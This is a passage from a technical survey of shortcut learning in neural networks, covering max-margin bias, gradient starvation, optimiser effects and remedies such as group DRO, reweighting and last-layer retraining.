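Under these conditions, the shortcut contributes more to the score than the core feature does, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n). The two contributions then sum to a negative number on a new minority example, and the noise is equally likely to raise or lower the score. Accuracy on new minority examples is therefore at most 50%.

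A corollary shows that shortcut learning doesn't require more parameters than training examples, though researchers often blame it on this excess. If d = τn for some τ below 1, the result still holds when k is smaller than both n/10 and τn/(C₁ log 3n).

The theorem alone doesn't explain the simulation, because the constants in its proof are far too large. C₂ is about 0.7, but C₁ is about 5.6 million, so a sample with 100 minority examples out of 1,000 would need more than four billion dimensions instead of the simulation's 300. For a billion training examples, the corollary allows at most eight exceptions. The proof uses crude bounds, so the effect could well begin at much smaller sizes.

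### When the max-margin classifier ignores the shortcut

In this example, the max-margin classifier uses the shortcut if the shortcut and noise coordinates together can separate the training examples, and otherwise uses only the core coordinate. The core-only classifier has a norm of 1. In any classifier with a smaller core weight, the shortcut and noise together must make up the lost margin on every training example. If no combination of them separates the examples, this is impossible, so the core-only classifier has the smallest norm. If some combination does, adding a little of it allows the core weight to fall by a small amount ε. This lowers the squared norm by about 2ε, while the added weights raise it by only a multiple of ε².

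The max-margin classifier therefore uses the shortcut only when the noise can memorise the exceptions. For Gaussian noise, a standard large-sample approximation estimates when this becomes possible. With 1,000 examples, 100 of them exceptions, and a scale factor of 10, it gives the following results:

| Dimensions | Max-margin classifier |
|---|---|
| Below about 260 | Uses only the core feature |
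| 300 | Core feature contributes roughly ten times as much as the shortcut |
| Above about 750 | Shortcut contributes more than the core feature |

These estimates support the corollary's main claim at realistic proportions, because 750 dimensions is fewer than the number of examples. But they also suggest that the max-margin classifier would get nearly all new minority examples right at 300 dimensions, where the trained model got only about 30% right. Either training was still far from its limit, or the optimiser was converging to a different limit. The simulation is good evidence that a model can combine a shortcut with memorisation, but weaker evidence that it does so because training approaches the max-margin classifier.

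In another run with 200 dimensions, Puli and colleagues' model reached 100% test accuracy but still put some weight on the shortcut. The max-margin classifier would put none on it, so that weight must also come from something other than convergence to that classifier.

If the number of dimensions stays fixed, more data eventually makes memorisation impossible. By the same approximation, the 298 noise coordinates and the shortcut can no longer separate the sample once it exceeds about 1,170 examples. Weight decay is a less reliable remedy because it also favours small norms. In a run with 800 dimensions, a very small penalty raised test accuracy to about 50%, but larger penalties lowered it below the accuracy reached with no penalty.

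Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues tested the role of noise directly on similar data in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024). The shortcut was again right 90% of the time, with a scale factor of 5. Without noise coordinates, the model learned the shortcut first but then moved to the core feature and did well on new minority examples. With noise coordinates, it memorised the minority training examples and kept using the shortcut. They also proved a version of this contrast for linear models with a vanishing weight penalty.

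### Equal margins rule out the shortcut

Max-margin classification requires every margin to be at least 1 but allows some to be much larger. Puli and colleagues' second theorem is about a linear classifier that gives every training example the same positive margin b. If there are fewer dimensions than examples, then with probability 1 this classifier puts a weight of b on the core feature and zero on everything else.

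This is because requiring equal margins gives one equation per example, and there are more examples than weights. Any weight on the shortcut would raise the margins of majority examples and lower those of minority examples. The noise would then have to cancel this difference exactly on every example, which is almost never possible when the noise is random.

Requiring equal margins is much stricter than requiring correct classification. When there are at least as many dimensions as examples, many classifiers can have equal margins, including some that use the shortcut, so the theorem no longer identifies a unique solution. The theorem still motivated the margin-control losses that Puli and colleagues propose as a remedy.

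### Geometric and statistical skews

Nagarajan and colleagues had already found two ways for a linear model to rely on a shortcut when the core features fully predict the label. Their theory covers tasks where the core features have the same distribution in training and outside it, and where the shortcut takes one of two values and is independent of the core features within each class.

They call the first cause a *geometric skew*. Using a fixed set of random features computed from MNIST digits, they found that the norm needed to give every example a margin of 1 grew with the number of examples. They suspect this is because larger samples contain more unusual digits, but do not prove it. Fitting a small minority group therefore takes a smaller norm than fitting the whole training set, so the max-margin classifier can use the shortcut for the majority and adjust its weights on the other features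 to handle the minority.

Let r be the smallest norm that fits the minority using only the core features, divided by the smallest norm that fits the whole sample that way. For a shortcut with values of +1 and −1, Nagarajan and colleagues prove, in simplified form, that its weight w_s satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w_s ≤ 1/r − 1

The weight on the shortcut is at least 0.6 when r is 0.04 and at most about 0.11 when r is 0.9. A weight of 1 is enough to turn a margin of 1 into −1 when the shortcut reverses. In the MNIST experiment, the max-margin classifier's accuracy on reversed data fell steadily as the correlation in training became stronger.

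The second cause, a *statistical skew*, arises because training stops after a finite time. Suppose the core feature equals the label and there is no noise, so the data consist of only four distinct points. The max-margin classifier then ignores the shortcut, however rare the exceptions are. If we replace cross-entropy with the similar loss e^(−margin) and train in infinitesimally small steps from zero, the weights after training time t are

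w_c = ½ ln[(1 + 2pt)(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

w_s = ½ ln[(1 + 2pt) / (1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

where w_c is the core weight and p is the share of examples where the shortcut is right. Early updates increase both weights. The core weight then keeps growing, while the shortcut weight levels off. With p = 0.9, the shortcut weight is 46% of the core weight at t = 10, 17% at t = 1,000 and still 8% at t = 1,000,000. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that this ratio falls as 1/log t for a wider class of tasks without geometric skews, and more slowly when the correlation is stronger.

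To isolate this effect in neural networks, they duplicated the majority examples until there were ten for every minority example. Duplication changes the early updates but not which classifier has the largest margin. On versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 with an added shortcut, networks trained on the duplicated data were more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut than networks trained on balanced data.

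Puli and colleagues argue that a positive weight on the shortcut doesn't by itself imply many errors. In the four-point example, the core weight is always larger than the shortcut weight, so the classifier never makes a mistake unless the shortcut's values grow. Their theorem directly compares the contributions of the core feature and the shortcut, and gives conditions under which minority accuracy is no better than chance. It also separates the core feature from the noise, whereas in Nagarajan and colleagues' bound the features that fit the minority may include incidental details of particular examples.

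### How much carries over to deep networks

Soudry and colleagues' result applies to deep networks only in special cases, such as when a single layer is trained after the pattern of active units has stopped changing. Later work extended the margin result to *homogeneous* networks, where multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. *Position* (2026) cites experiments on MNIST and CIFAR in which margins, measured relative to the size of the weights, kept growing after the networks had fitted the training data.

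A preference for a large margin relative to the weights does not necessarily favour the shortcut in a deep network, because the network can also change its features during training. The size of the weights needed to use a feature then depends on how the network computes it, not on a fixed scale factor such as 10. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) notes that the connection between gradient descent and margins is more complicated in neural networks.

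The evidence is consistent with the margin account but does not rule out other explanations. Puli and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 200 hidden units on 3,000 examples of their artificial data, this time with 100 dimensions. Its training loss fell below 10⁻¹⁰, yet its accuracy on reversed data stayed below 40%. With about 20,000 weights, the network had ample capacity to memorise the exceptions.

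Puli and colleagues ran standard training on CelebA with two combinations of learning rate and weight decay. The larger values gave a worst-group accuracy of 72.8%, about 20 points above the other combination. At the best point in that run, the majority and minority groups both had losses of about 0.4, so their margins were similar. They suggest that the less stable training kept margins from growing, but the two settings could also have changed which features the network learned. The core feature also doesn't perfectly predict the label on CelebA, where they found visibly blond people labelled as not blond.

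*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) instead attributes the benefit of large learning rates to the gradients from confidently misclassified minority examples. Separating the two explanations would require changing the margins without changing the learning rate.

### Causes other than margins

Max-margin bias can explain why a network uses a heuristic that fits the training data only as well as the alternatives, because the bias selects among classifiers that already fit that data. It can also decide between features with equal population loss, since gradient descent will favour whichever feature needs smaller weights. It does not explain why the Bayes-optimal predictor uses a distribution-optimal shortcut. If a network memorises the flipped labels in Coloured MNIST, a preference for large margins might increase its use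 of colour, but it would be needed to explain only the use of colour beyond the optimal predictor's.

The account also doesn't explain heuristics that are not optimal on the training data, such as the one in LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR proof. Their network still gets most minority examples wrong, so it hasn't reached the stage where gradient descent selects among classifiers that fit all of that data.

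Shortcuts also appear in Hermann and colleagues' experiments with squared error, which penalises margins above the target value. They appear in the regression problems that Bombari and Mondelli study, which have no classification margins, and in Lim and colleagues' linear networks, despite a penalty on large margins.

The optimiser matters too. In a simple demonstration by Soudry and colleagues, Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, did not approach the max-margin classifier that gradient descent approaches. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares Adam with stochastic gradient descent on artificial data containing a core feature and a shortcut. Networks trained with either optimiser learned the shortcut early. The network trained with stochastic gradient descent kept it while gradually learning some of the core feature, whereas the one trained with Adam soon lost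 it and learned the core feature instead.

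## How features learned early block better ones

A preference for large margins matters mostly late in training, but a network can start relying on a shortcut much earlier. Networks learn some features far faster than others, and once a network has learned an easy feature, it may learn a better one only slowly or not at all.

### Gradient starvation

Under cross-entropy, the size of an example's error signal equals the probability that the network still gives to the wrong label, so examples with larger margins change the weights less. If one feature makes the network confident in the correct label for most examples, those examples provide little error signal for learning a second feature, even if every one of them contains it. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) analyses this effect.

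Suppose that a core feature and a shortcut each take the values +1 and −1. The core feature always equals the label, and the shortcut equals it on all but a share λ of examples. A linear classifier has so far learned only the shortcut, with weight v. The examples then pull the weight on the core feature upwards with an average strength of

(1 − λ)σ(−v) + λσ(v)

where σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). Before the classifier has learned anything, v is 0 and the strength is 0.5. The best rule that uses only the shortcut has v = ln((1 − λ)/λ), and the strength there is 2λ(1 − λ).

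| Minority share | Pull on the core weight after learning the shortcut | Fraction of the initial pull |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 | 36% |
| 5% | 0.095 | 19% |
| 1% | 0.020 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 0.4% |

The shortcut slows the learning of the core feature, and does so more when exceptions are rarer. But as long as some examples contradict the shortcut, the gradient keeps increasing the core weight, so a classifier trained on these data for long enough will rely mostly on the core feature. If the shortcut has no exceptions, the classifier can bring the loss towards zero just by increasing the shortcut's weight, v, and the gradient on the core weight fades.

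*Gradient Starvation* demonstrates a shortcut with no exceptions in the training data, using points in the plane that form two crescents. In one arrangement, no straight line separates the classes, and a two-layer network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that the horizontal coordinate alone could separate the classes by a small margin. The network no longer used the vertical coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to the data. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, a different optimiser and a different architecture all failed to restore the curved boundary. Both boundaries fit every training point, so they tie on the training data, and the network relied on the feature it learned faster.

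The paper's theorem is about something slightly different. It treats the network as a linear function of its parameters, so each feature has a fixed strength sⱼ, and the trained network has a response zⱼ to it. Feature i starves feature j if

dzⱼ*/d(sᵢ²) < 0

where the star marks the optimum of cross-entropy plus a penalty on the weights. In words, making feature i stronger reduces how much the trained network uses feature j. The researchers prove this for two features of unequal strength, when the stronger one also contributes slightly to the examples that depend mainly on the weaker one. Because the theorem describes an optimum, it concerns where training ends and not the order in which the network learns. A network that starves a feature in this sense has found the best rule for the penalised loss, and its rule may still have a higher population loss than another.

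The paper's Coloured MNIST experiment doesn't isolate starvation, because colour is a distribution-optimal shortcut there and a good predictor would follow it even after learning shape perfectly. Standard training gave 91.1% accuracy on the training data and 23.7% on the test data. Spectral decoupling, the paper's proposed remedy, raised test accuracy to 68.4% but lowered training accuracy to 70.0%. The Bayes-optimal predictor would get 85% on the training distribution, so the remedy moved the network away from the optimum.

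Starvation fully explains a model's failure to rely on the core feature only when the shortcut alone can bring the training loss close to zero. In the linear example that Puli and colleagues use to dispute the idea that a shortcut must improve prediction, the shortcut is wrong 10% of the time, so according to the table above, over a third of the initial pull on the core weight should remain. The pull disappeared because the model memorised the exceptions. Starvation alone would have delayed learning of the core feature, but starvation and memorisation together stopped the model from learning to rely on it.

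### A shortcut that wins on fresh data

Memorisation can't make the shortcut win in LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR proof, because their network never sees the same batch twice. Noise that happens to identify one minority example doesn't help the network classify the next, and on average a step that lowers the training loss also lowers the population loss. If the shortcut still wins, the cause must be how quickly the network learns each feature.

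Each input has d coordinates. The label is the XOR of the first two, without noise, and the third is the shortcut, which is wrong on a share λ of the examples. The network has two layers of weights with ReLUs between them, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains both layers together on cross-entropy.

Neither of the first two coordinates correlates with the label by itself, so how fast a neuron begins to learn XOR depends on how well its random starting weights already align with the right combination of the two. In d dimensions, the part of the weight vector that aligns is typically about 1/√d of its length. The shortcut correlates with the label directly, so every neuron gets a full-strength gradient towards it from the first step. The weights for both features can then grow exponentially at similar rates, but the shortcut has a head start of roughly a factor of √d.

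LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into three phases. Here η is the learning rate, θ is the length of each neuron's starting weight vector, and the phase durations omit constant factors.

| Phase | Number of steps | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ia | √(log d / d) / η | Each neuron's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the neuron's output weight |
| Ib | log log d / η | The shortcut weights grow exponentially, until the shortcut determines nearly every prediction |
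| II | (log d / log log d + log(1/θ)) / η | The shortcut weights grow more slowly, and XOR learning stays suppressed |

At the end of phase Ib, majority examples have positive margins and minority examples have negative margins of about the same size. The XOR weights are still small, but nothing has suppressed them yet.

Suppression begins in phase II and has two causes. The first is gradient starvation, in which the majority examples contribute little to the gradient because the network already classifies them with high confidence. The second is specific to ReLUs. A neuron can help to compute XOR only if the first two coordinates sometimes determine whether it switches on. Once the shortcut, which is the third coordinate, has the largest weight in a neuron, it nearly always determines this instead. The neuron then acts as a linear function of the other coordinates, and no linear function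 can represent XOR. The bound on how fast the XOR weights can grow shrinks exponentially as the shortcut weights increase.

The main theorem says that after about log(d)/η steps, with probability at least 1 − d^(−C),

majority accuracy ≥ 1 − d^(−C)

minority accuracy ≤ d^(−C)

for some constant C. As d increases, the first tends to 100% and the second to zero, far below the 50% expected from guessing. If the starting weights are very small, the theorem requires larger batches, so the network fails even with far more data than it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

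The theorem requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, so the minority share must approach zero as the dimension grows. With natural logarithms, 1/log d falls slowly, from 0.22 at 100 dimensions to 0.07 at a million. But the condition describes the limit, so we can't use it to determine whether a 5% minority, as in Waterbirds, is small enough at a particular dimension. The theorem also describes the network at only one point in training, so it doesn't establish whether XOR would emerge later.

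### When the exceptions do not vanish

Only phase II requires the minority fraction λ to approach zero. If λ stays constant, the minority examples eventually stop the shortcut weights from growing. This happens when the typical margin reaches ln((1 − λ)/λ), the value at which the linear classifier in the earlier example made the best use of the shortcut. If the margin goes above this value, the shortcut weights shrink, which weakens the suppression of XOR.

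LaBonte and Muthukumar tested this in simulations with 100 coordinates and ten neurons. When the minority share was large enough, several neurons began to learn XOR around step 500. The neurons split into one group for XOR and one for the shortcut, and the shortcut group remained even after the network had learned XOR. In similar runs with 50 neurons and larger minority shares, the network eventually classified both majority and minority examples perfectly.

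They also worked out an idealised version with a single neuron. If its XOR weight starts at w₀, it overtakes the shortcut weight at time

τ = ln(√γ / w₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ), where γ = ln((1 − λ)/λ)

Time here is the learning rate times the number of steps. The factor 2λ(1 − λ) is the remaining pull from the linear example. With w₀ = 0.01, overtaking takes about 13 units of time for a 10% minority, 59 for 1% and 404 for 0.1%. The calculation ignores interactions between neurons. It also ignores the effect of XOR learning on the margins until the two weights are close. LaBonte and Muthukumar leave the full analysis open.

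Earlier experiments support this. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) also trained networks on unlimited fresh data with a core feature that fully predicted the label. In one set of tasks, the core feature and the shortcut were both parities, which are products of several coordinates (XOR is the simplest case). Simpler shortcuts delayed learning of the core feature more, but even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature delayed it. Making the shortcut more reliable had little effect up to a threshold, after which the delay rose steeply. Even when the shortcut agreed with the label 99% of the time, the network eventually computed the core feature perfectly.

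The network didn't always learn the shortcut before the core feature. Qiu and colleagues also used features with a staircase structure, in which learning a simple part makes the next part easier. With these features, the network learned parts of both at the same time, so there was no early stage in which it knew only the shortcut.

With fresh data and a constant proportion of minority examples, the heuristic seems to be a stage that the network passes through, though this stage can be very long if the minority is rare. On a fixed sample, the network may memorise the minority examples before it has learned the core feature, after which they contribute little to the gradient. Consistent with this, Qiu and colleagues found that slower learning of the core feature on unlimited data went with worse performance on limited datasets. Tracking the loss on held-out minority examples during training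 can help show whether a network is only delayed. If this loss is still falling, more training may be enough. If it has levelled off or started to rise while the loss on the minority training examples is close to zero, the network has probably memorised those training examples.

### Multiplication

A network can also stop improving while its training loss is still high. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to multiply two four-digit numbers. They compared two methods on the same 80,800 problems. The first, which they call standard fine-tuning although the network started from random weights, used examples that contained only the problem and the answer. In the second, the examples at first included the written steps of the calculation, and the researchers removed a few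 more steps in each pass through the data until only the problem and the answer were left.

A network with two layers and four attention heads (units that select which earlier positions to read from) computed fewer than 1% of products correctly after standard fine-tuning, but 100% when trained with steps that were gradually removed, so it can represent a correct rule. A 12-layer network with eight heads did no better than the small one under standard fine-tuning.

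The product has up to eight digits, which the network writes from right to left. Multiplying each digit of one number by each digit of the other gives 16 pairwise products. The last digit of the final product depends on only one of these, but the fourth from the right depends on ten. Under standard fine-tuning, the network first learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and then the third from the right. It never learned the four in the middle.

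The network got about 81% of individual digits right. It must have gotten the middle digits right more than 60% of the time on average, far above chance, even if it never missed the other four. It had therefore learned some partial rule for the middle digits and failed to improve on it.

The easy digits had stopped producing errors, so the middle digits were the only source of loss. They still produced gradients, so gradient starvation doesn't explain this plateau. Memorisation doesn't explain it either, because the network got only about 1% of its training problems right, even after 60 passes through the data. By the earlier classification, the network had learned a suboptimal heuristic that is worse on the sample.

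Bai and colleagues compared a network that learned multiplication with one that failed, and they conclude that the failed network's training reached a local optimum without the long-range dependencies that multiplication requires. They changed single digits of the two factors and recorded how each network's scores for the digits of the answer changed. The successful network's scores responded to every digit that matters, while the failed network's scores did not respond to many of the digits that affect the middle of the answer. They could also read the running total of the calculation from the successful network's internal activity far more accurately than from the failed network's. To check this explanation, they trained a network to predict the running total as an additional task, and it reached 99% accuracy without seeing written steps.

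The failure is less general than the paper's title implies. Bai and colleagues mention an earlier model with two billion parameters that reached 95%, so their result with 12 layers doesn't show that larger models can't learn the task. Both of their successful methods also gave the network information about intermediate steps, so it remains unclear whether any training method could find the rule from 80,800 answers alone.

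In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) argues that the long-range dependency comes from how the computation is laid out, not from multiplication itself. In long multiplication by hand, each step involves only neighbouring digits. Wei placed the product of every pair of binary digits on a two-dimensional grid, where each step needs only a cell and its immediate neighbours. A network with 321 parameters learned the rule for one step from numbers of two to six binary digits. Applied repeatedly, it gave the right answer in every test, with numbers of up to 4,096 digits.

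This shows that a local procedure exists and that a very small network can learn it, but Bai and colleagues may still have diagnosed their own network correctly, because the two experiments differ. Wei used binary numbers, supplied all the digit products as input, and trained the network on correct single steps. Bai and colleagues' standard network had to discover the intermediate steps from decimal answers. Wei also tested whether the rule extends to longer numbers, while Bai and colleagues tested their network on new problems of the same length.

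Changing the layout alone was not enough. Transformers trained on the same grid learned the single step perfectly but failed when Wei applied them repeatedly to longer numbers. Wei regards layout and architecture as a single choice and blames the combination of Transformers with digits in a row. On that view, how hard a rule is to learn depends on the network and the input format as well as the task. But Wei also describes earlier work that kept that combination and raised accuracy on five-digit multiplication at a fixed length from 0% to 99.9%. The improvement came from reversing the order of the answer's digits, adding layers, and choosing and ordering the training problems more carefully, so the plateau also depends on the details of training.

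### Optimisers learn features in different orders

SGD changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, so a feature with a strong gradient develops first. Adam sets a separate step size for each weight, so weights with small gradients get a larger share of the change than they do under SGD. Muon, a more recent optimiser, treats each layer's weights as a matrix. It splits the update into independent directions and makes them all about the same size, regardless of the gradient's strength along each.

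*The Rich and the Simple* tests gradient descent and Adam on data for which the Bayes-optimal boundary is bent. Gradient descent learned a straight boundary that used only one coordinate, while Adam learned a bent one, closer to the optimum. The straight boundary is a suboptimal heuristic, but Adam's accuracy on new examples was only 0.3 to 0.6 points higher in two-dimensional versions of the task. The researchers also proved this difference between the methods for a simplified form of Adam and a loss under which every example has equal influence on the gradient, however confident the network is. Gradient starvation cannot occur under such a loss, so it isn't the only reason gradient descent tends to learn simple rules.

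The differences were larger on images where a shortcut conflicted with the core feature:

| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with a coloured patch, colours reversed at test | 66.6% | 86% |
| Digit above a vehicle, worst-group accuracy | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| The same vehicle task, after refitting the last layer on balanced groups | 71.0% | 84.7% |

In the vehicle task, the digit predicted the correct label 95% of the time, while the vehicle always did. The last row shows that even the network trained with SGD had learned a good deal about vehicles, although it hardly used that information in its predictions. Adam also had better worst-group accuracy than SGD on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and a version of MNLI.

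Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) found a similar advantage for Muon in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*. They analysed a linear model trained with squared error on classes of unequal size. When the classes make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data, their formulas show that gradient descent takes almost twice as long to learn the component for the rarest class as for the most common, whereas a simplified form of Muon finishes learning the rarest class's component first. Both methods reach the same solution, so the choice between them matters only if training stops early. On a version of Coloured MNIST in which 99% of the digits had their usual colour, Muon did better than two related optimisers on digits with an unusual colour, again mainly early in training.

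Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, obtained the opposite result with a different shortcut. They added one bright pixel to each MNIST image, in a position that indicated the digit. A convolutional network trained with SGD relied on the digit's shape for much longer than one trained with Muon before it began to use the pixel. When the pixel indicated a different digit from the one shown, the SGD network followed the shape more often, and the Muon network followed the pixel more often.

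They then varied the brightness of the pixel. SGD did better than Muon when the pixel was faint and worse when it was bright. This fits the theory that SGD learns the strongest feature first, which helps when that is the core feature and hurts when it is the shortcut. Muon learns both at similar rates, so it still learns a weak core feature but also picks up a weak shortcut. Earlier comparisons mostly used shortcuts that were easy to learn, which may have favoured Adam and Muon.

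Shape and pixel both always indicated the right digit in training, so this experiment shows how optimisers favour one of two equally predictive features over the other. The comparisons in *The Rich and the Simple* and by Vasudeva and colleagues are closer to tests of suboptimal heuristics, since their shortcuts were usually less reliable than the core feature. None of these studies tested Adam or Muon on the XOR problem, and LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem covers only SGD.

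Learning everything at once can also prevent a network from finding a rule that several tasks share. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a two-layer Transformer to continue sequences that move around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. When trained with SGD, it continued sequences with steps of −2, which it had never seen, almost as well as those with steps of 2. When trained with Muon, it learned the training sequences but did poorly on the new ones.

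## What to do when the shortcut is optimal on the training distribution

The choice of optimiser affects which features a network learns and when, but not which predictor has the lowest population loss. On Coloured MNIST, the best predictor that ignores colour has a loss of 0.56, so any network that gets closer to the optimum of 0.35 must use colour to some extent. A better optimiser leads towards the shortcut because it brings the loss closer to 0.35. So do a larger network, which can represent the optimal rule more exactly, and more data from the same source, which makes the sample more representative of the distribution.

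Removing a shortcut that is optimal on the training distribution requires changing the data, the objective or the information the learner receives, so that a different predictor becomes the best one. That predictor will do worse on the original distribution. On Coloured MNIST, digit shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in any setting, while colour does so 85% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test data. No fixed rule can reach 85% in training and also 75% when the colour correlation reverses, so a classifier that keeps its 75% loses ten percentage points on the training distribution.

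### Balancing the groups

One can sort the training examples into groups by label and shortcut value, then discard examples at random until every group is the size of the smallest. For Coloured MNIST, this *subsampling* keeps about 30% of the images. Colour matches the label in half of them, so it no longer helps predict the label, and the best predictor uses shape alone. *Reweighting* keeps every example but divides its loss by its group's share of the data. The expected loss then equals that on balanced data, up to a constant factor.

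Both methods need someone to annotate the shortcut in every training example, and both need some examples in every group. They also assume that the shortcut is unrelated to the core feature among examples with the same label. Coloured MNIST meets this condition because colour depends only on the final label.

The variant in which colour matches the provisional label does not meet that condition. Before balancing, colour adds no information. After balancing by final label and colour, the label that shape indicates is right 59% of the time when colour agrees with it and 86% of the time when colour disagrees. The best predictor on the balanced data would therefore rely less on shape when colour agrees. Because balancing has made a redundant shortcut optimal on the new distribution, the conditional information test is worth running both before and after balancing.

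### Counterfactual examples

A counterfactual example is a copy of a training example in which only the shortcut has changed. If we add a copy of every Coloured MNIST image with the opposite colour and the same label, colour carries no information about shape or label, and the optimal predictor ignores it. Adding these copies also works in the variant where balancing fails.

The method assumes that the edit doesn't change the true label and leaves no traces that correlate with it. Recolouring a digit is easy, but editing photographs and text requires human editors or generative models. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, warn that edited examples can be hard to obtain for language, and that networks may not generalise well from them.

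*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) argues for generating counterexamples because group-based methods have three weaknesses. It is often unclear where the group labels would come from. A few examples from a minority group don't represent the variety within it, however heavily they are weighted. And the groups shrink with each additional shortcut, so that two labels and five two-valued shortcuts already split the data into 64 groups.

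### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss in the objective with the loss of whichever group has the highest:

min over θ of max over g of E[ℓ(θ; x, y) | group g]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and ℓ for the loss on an example. Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At every step, it increases the weights of groups with high losses, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and takes a gradient step in proportion to them. Unlike fixed reweighting, this accounts for a group's difficulty as well as its size.

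They compared the methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and MNLI. In this version of MNLI, the shortcut is a negation word, which often appears in examples labeled "contradiction". Each cell gives average accuracy first and worst-group accuracy second.

| Dataset | Standard training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
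| MNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Group DRO lost 3.5 points of average accuracy on Waterbirds, but better training could recover these points, unlike the ten lost on Coloured MNIST. The 3.5 points reflect how well these networks recognise birds. If the bird determines the label, a network that recognised every bird would lose nothing by ignoring the background.

The groups have to separate the examples where the shortcut works from those where it fails. If we group Coloured MNIST images by label and colour, the shape rule has a loss of 0.56 in all four groups, and no predictor has a lower worst-group loss. If we instead use the two parts of the training data as the groups, a rule that follows colour does worse on the part where colour matches the label 80% of the time. But the best predictor for that part still follows colour, because shape matches the label only 75%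 of the time. That predictor would be right only 10% of the time on the test data.

Zhou and colleagues give an example in which no weighting of the groups helps. The shortcut is present in half the examples of each of two groups. In the first group, the label is always positive when the shortcut is present and equally likely to be positive or negative when it is absent. In the second, the label is always negative when the shortcut is absent and equally likely to be either when it is present. More weight on the first group strengthens the correlation between presence and a positive label but weakens the one between absence and a negative label, so the shortcut matches the label 75% of the time whatever the weights. Their alternative, group-conditional DRO, also adjusts the weights of examples within each group.

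In a reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender found that group DRO generally brought larger improvements than retraining only the last layer, but needed more compute. They attribute the larger improvements to group DRO's use of the whole training set and its ability to change every layer.

### Networks that fit every example

The results in the table depend on strong regularisation or early stopping. With ordinary settings, group DRO fitted the CelebA training examples as completely as standard training did, and its worst-group test accuracy was no higher than standard training's 41.1%. Once the loss is close to zero in every group, group DRO has nothing left to correct. Raising the penalty on the squared weights from 0.0001 to 0.1 increased group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA to 86.7%. The same penalty reduced standard training's worst-group accuracy to 37.8%, so regularisation helps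 only with an objective that protects the minority.

Reweighting has a similar problem, because its effect fades as training continues. In a linear classifier, an example's gradient shrinks exponentially as its margin grows, so multiplying its loss by ω has the same effect as lowering its margin by ln ω. The largest group in Waterbirds has 3,498 pictures and the smallest has 56, so reweighting multiplies the loss on the smallest group's examples by about 62 relative to the largest group's. This is equivalent to lowering their margins by ln 62, or about 4, which matters early in training but makes little difference once margins have grown to 100. In the limit, the weighted and unweighted losses lead to the same max-margin classifier.

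Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained models of increasing size with reweighting in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. On CelebA, the smallest network reached 74.4% worst-group accuracy, although it misclassified 12.4% of the training examples in its worst group. The widest networks fitted every training example but fell below 40% on the worst group. On Waterbirds, a small model reached 73.4% worst-group accuracy, while models large enough to fit every training example reached 57.6% at best. Average accuracy improved with size on both datasets.

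They explain the decline by the number of examples that a model has to memorise. Coloured MNIST illustrates this. A network that relies on shape and still fits every label must memorise the 25% of images where shape predicts the wrong label, while one that relies on colour must memorise only 15%. Reweighting doesn't change these counts. After subsampling, colour predicts the wrong label on half the images and shape still does on a quarter, so relying on shape requires less memorisation.

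The paper proves a version of this for linear classifiers with a noisy core feature. A rule based on that feature has to memorise a fixed fraction of the whole sample, so its squared norm grows with the sample size, while a shortcut rule's squared norm grows only with the size of the minority. If at most one example in 2,001 contradicts the shortcut, and there are enough noise coordinates to use for memorising, the max-margin classifier misclassifies at least two thirds of some group. Without noise coordinates, reweighting can keep the error below a quarter in every group. The theorem requires a far smaller minority than Waterbirds has, so it supports the mechanism more than the size of the effect on Waterbirds.

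Subsampling worked as the explanation predicts. A large network trained on 3.4% of the CelebA images reached 84.9% accuracy on the worst group and 88.9% on average, while the best reweighted model, trained on all the images, reached 74.4% and 88.7%. Standard training reaches about 95% on average, so subsampling still lowers average accuracy, partly because it discards most of the data.

### Retraining the last layer

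A remedy that takes less compute keeps the trained network but replaces its last layer, which combines the features that earlier layers compute. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, train a network in the standard way, freeze everything below the last layer, and fit a new last layer on a small held-out set in which all groups are the same size. Only this set needs group labels. The method assumes the frozen layers already represent the core feature.

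For Waterbirds, that assumption holds well. A network trained on the usual data reached 73.8% accuracy on its worst group, and 93.7% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The same change raised worst-group accuracy from 38.4% to 94% for a network trained without any birds on the wrong background. Both networks were pretrained on a large image collection, and much of their ability to recognize birds may have come from that. In experiments without pretraining, on images with a simple digit above a harder picture, a new last layer could recover the harder feature in most cases. The exception was photographs of cars and trucks with digits that had always matched the label in training.

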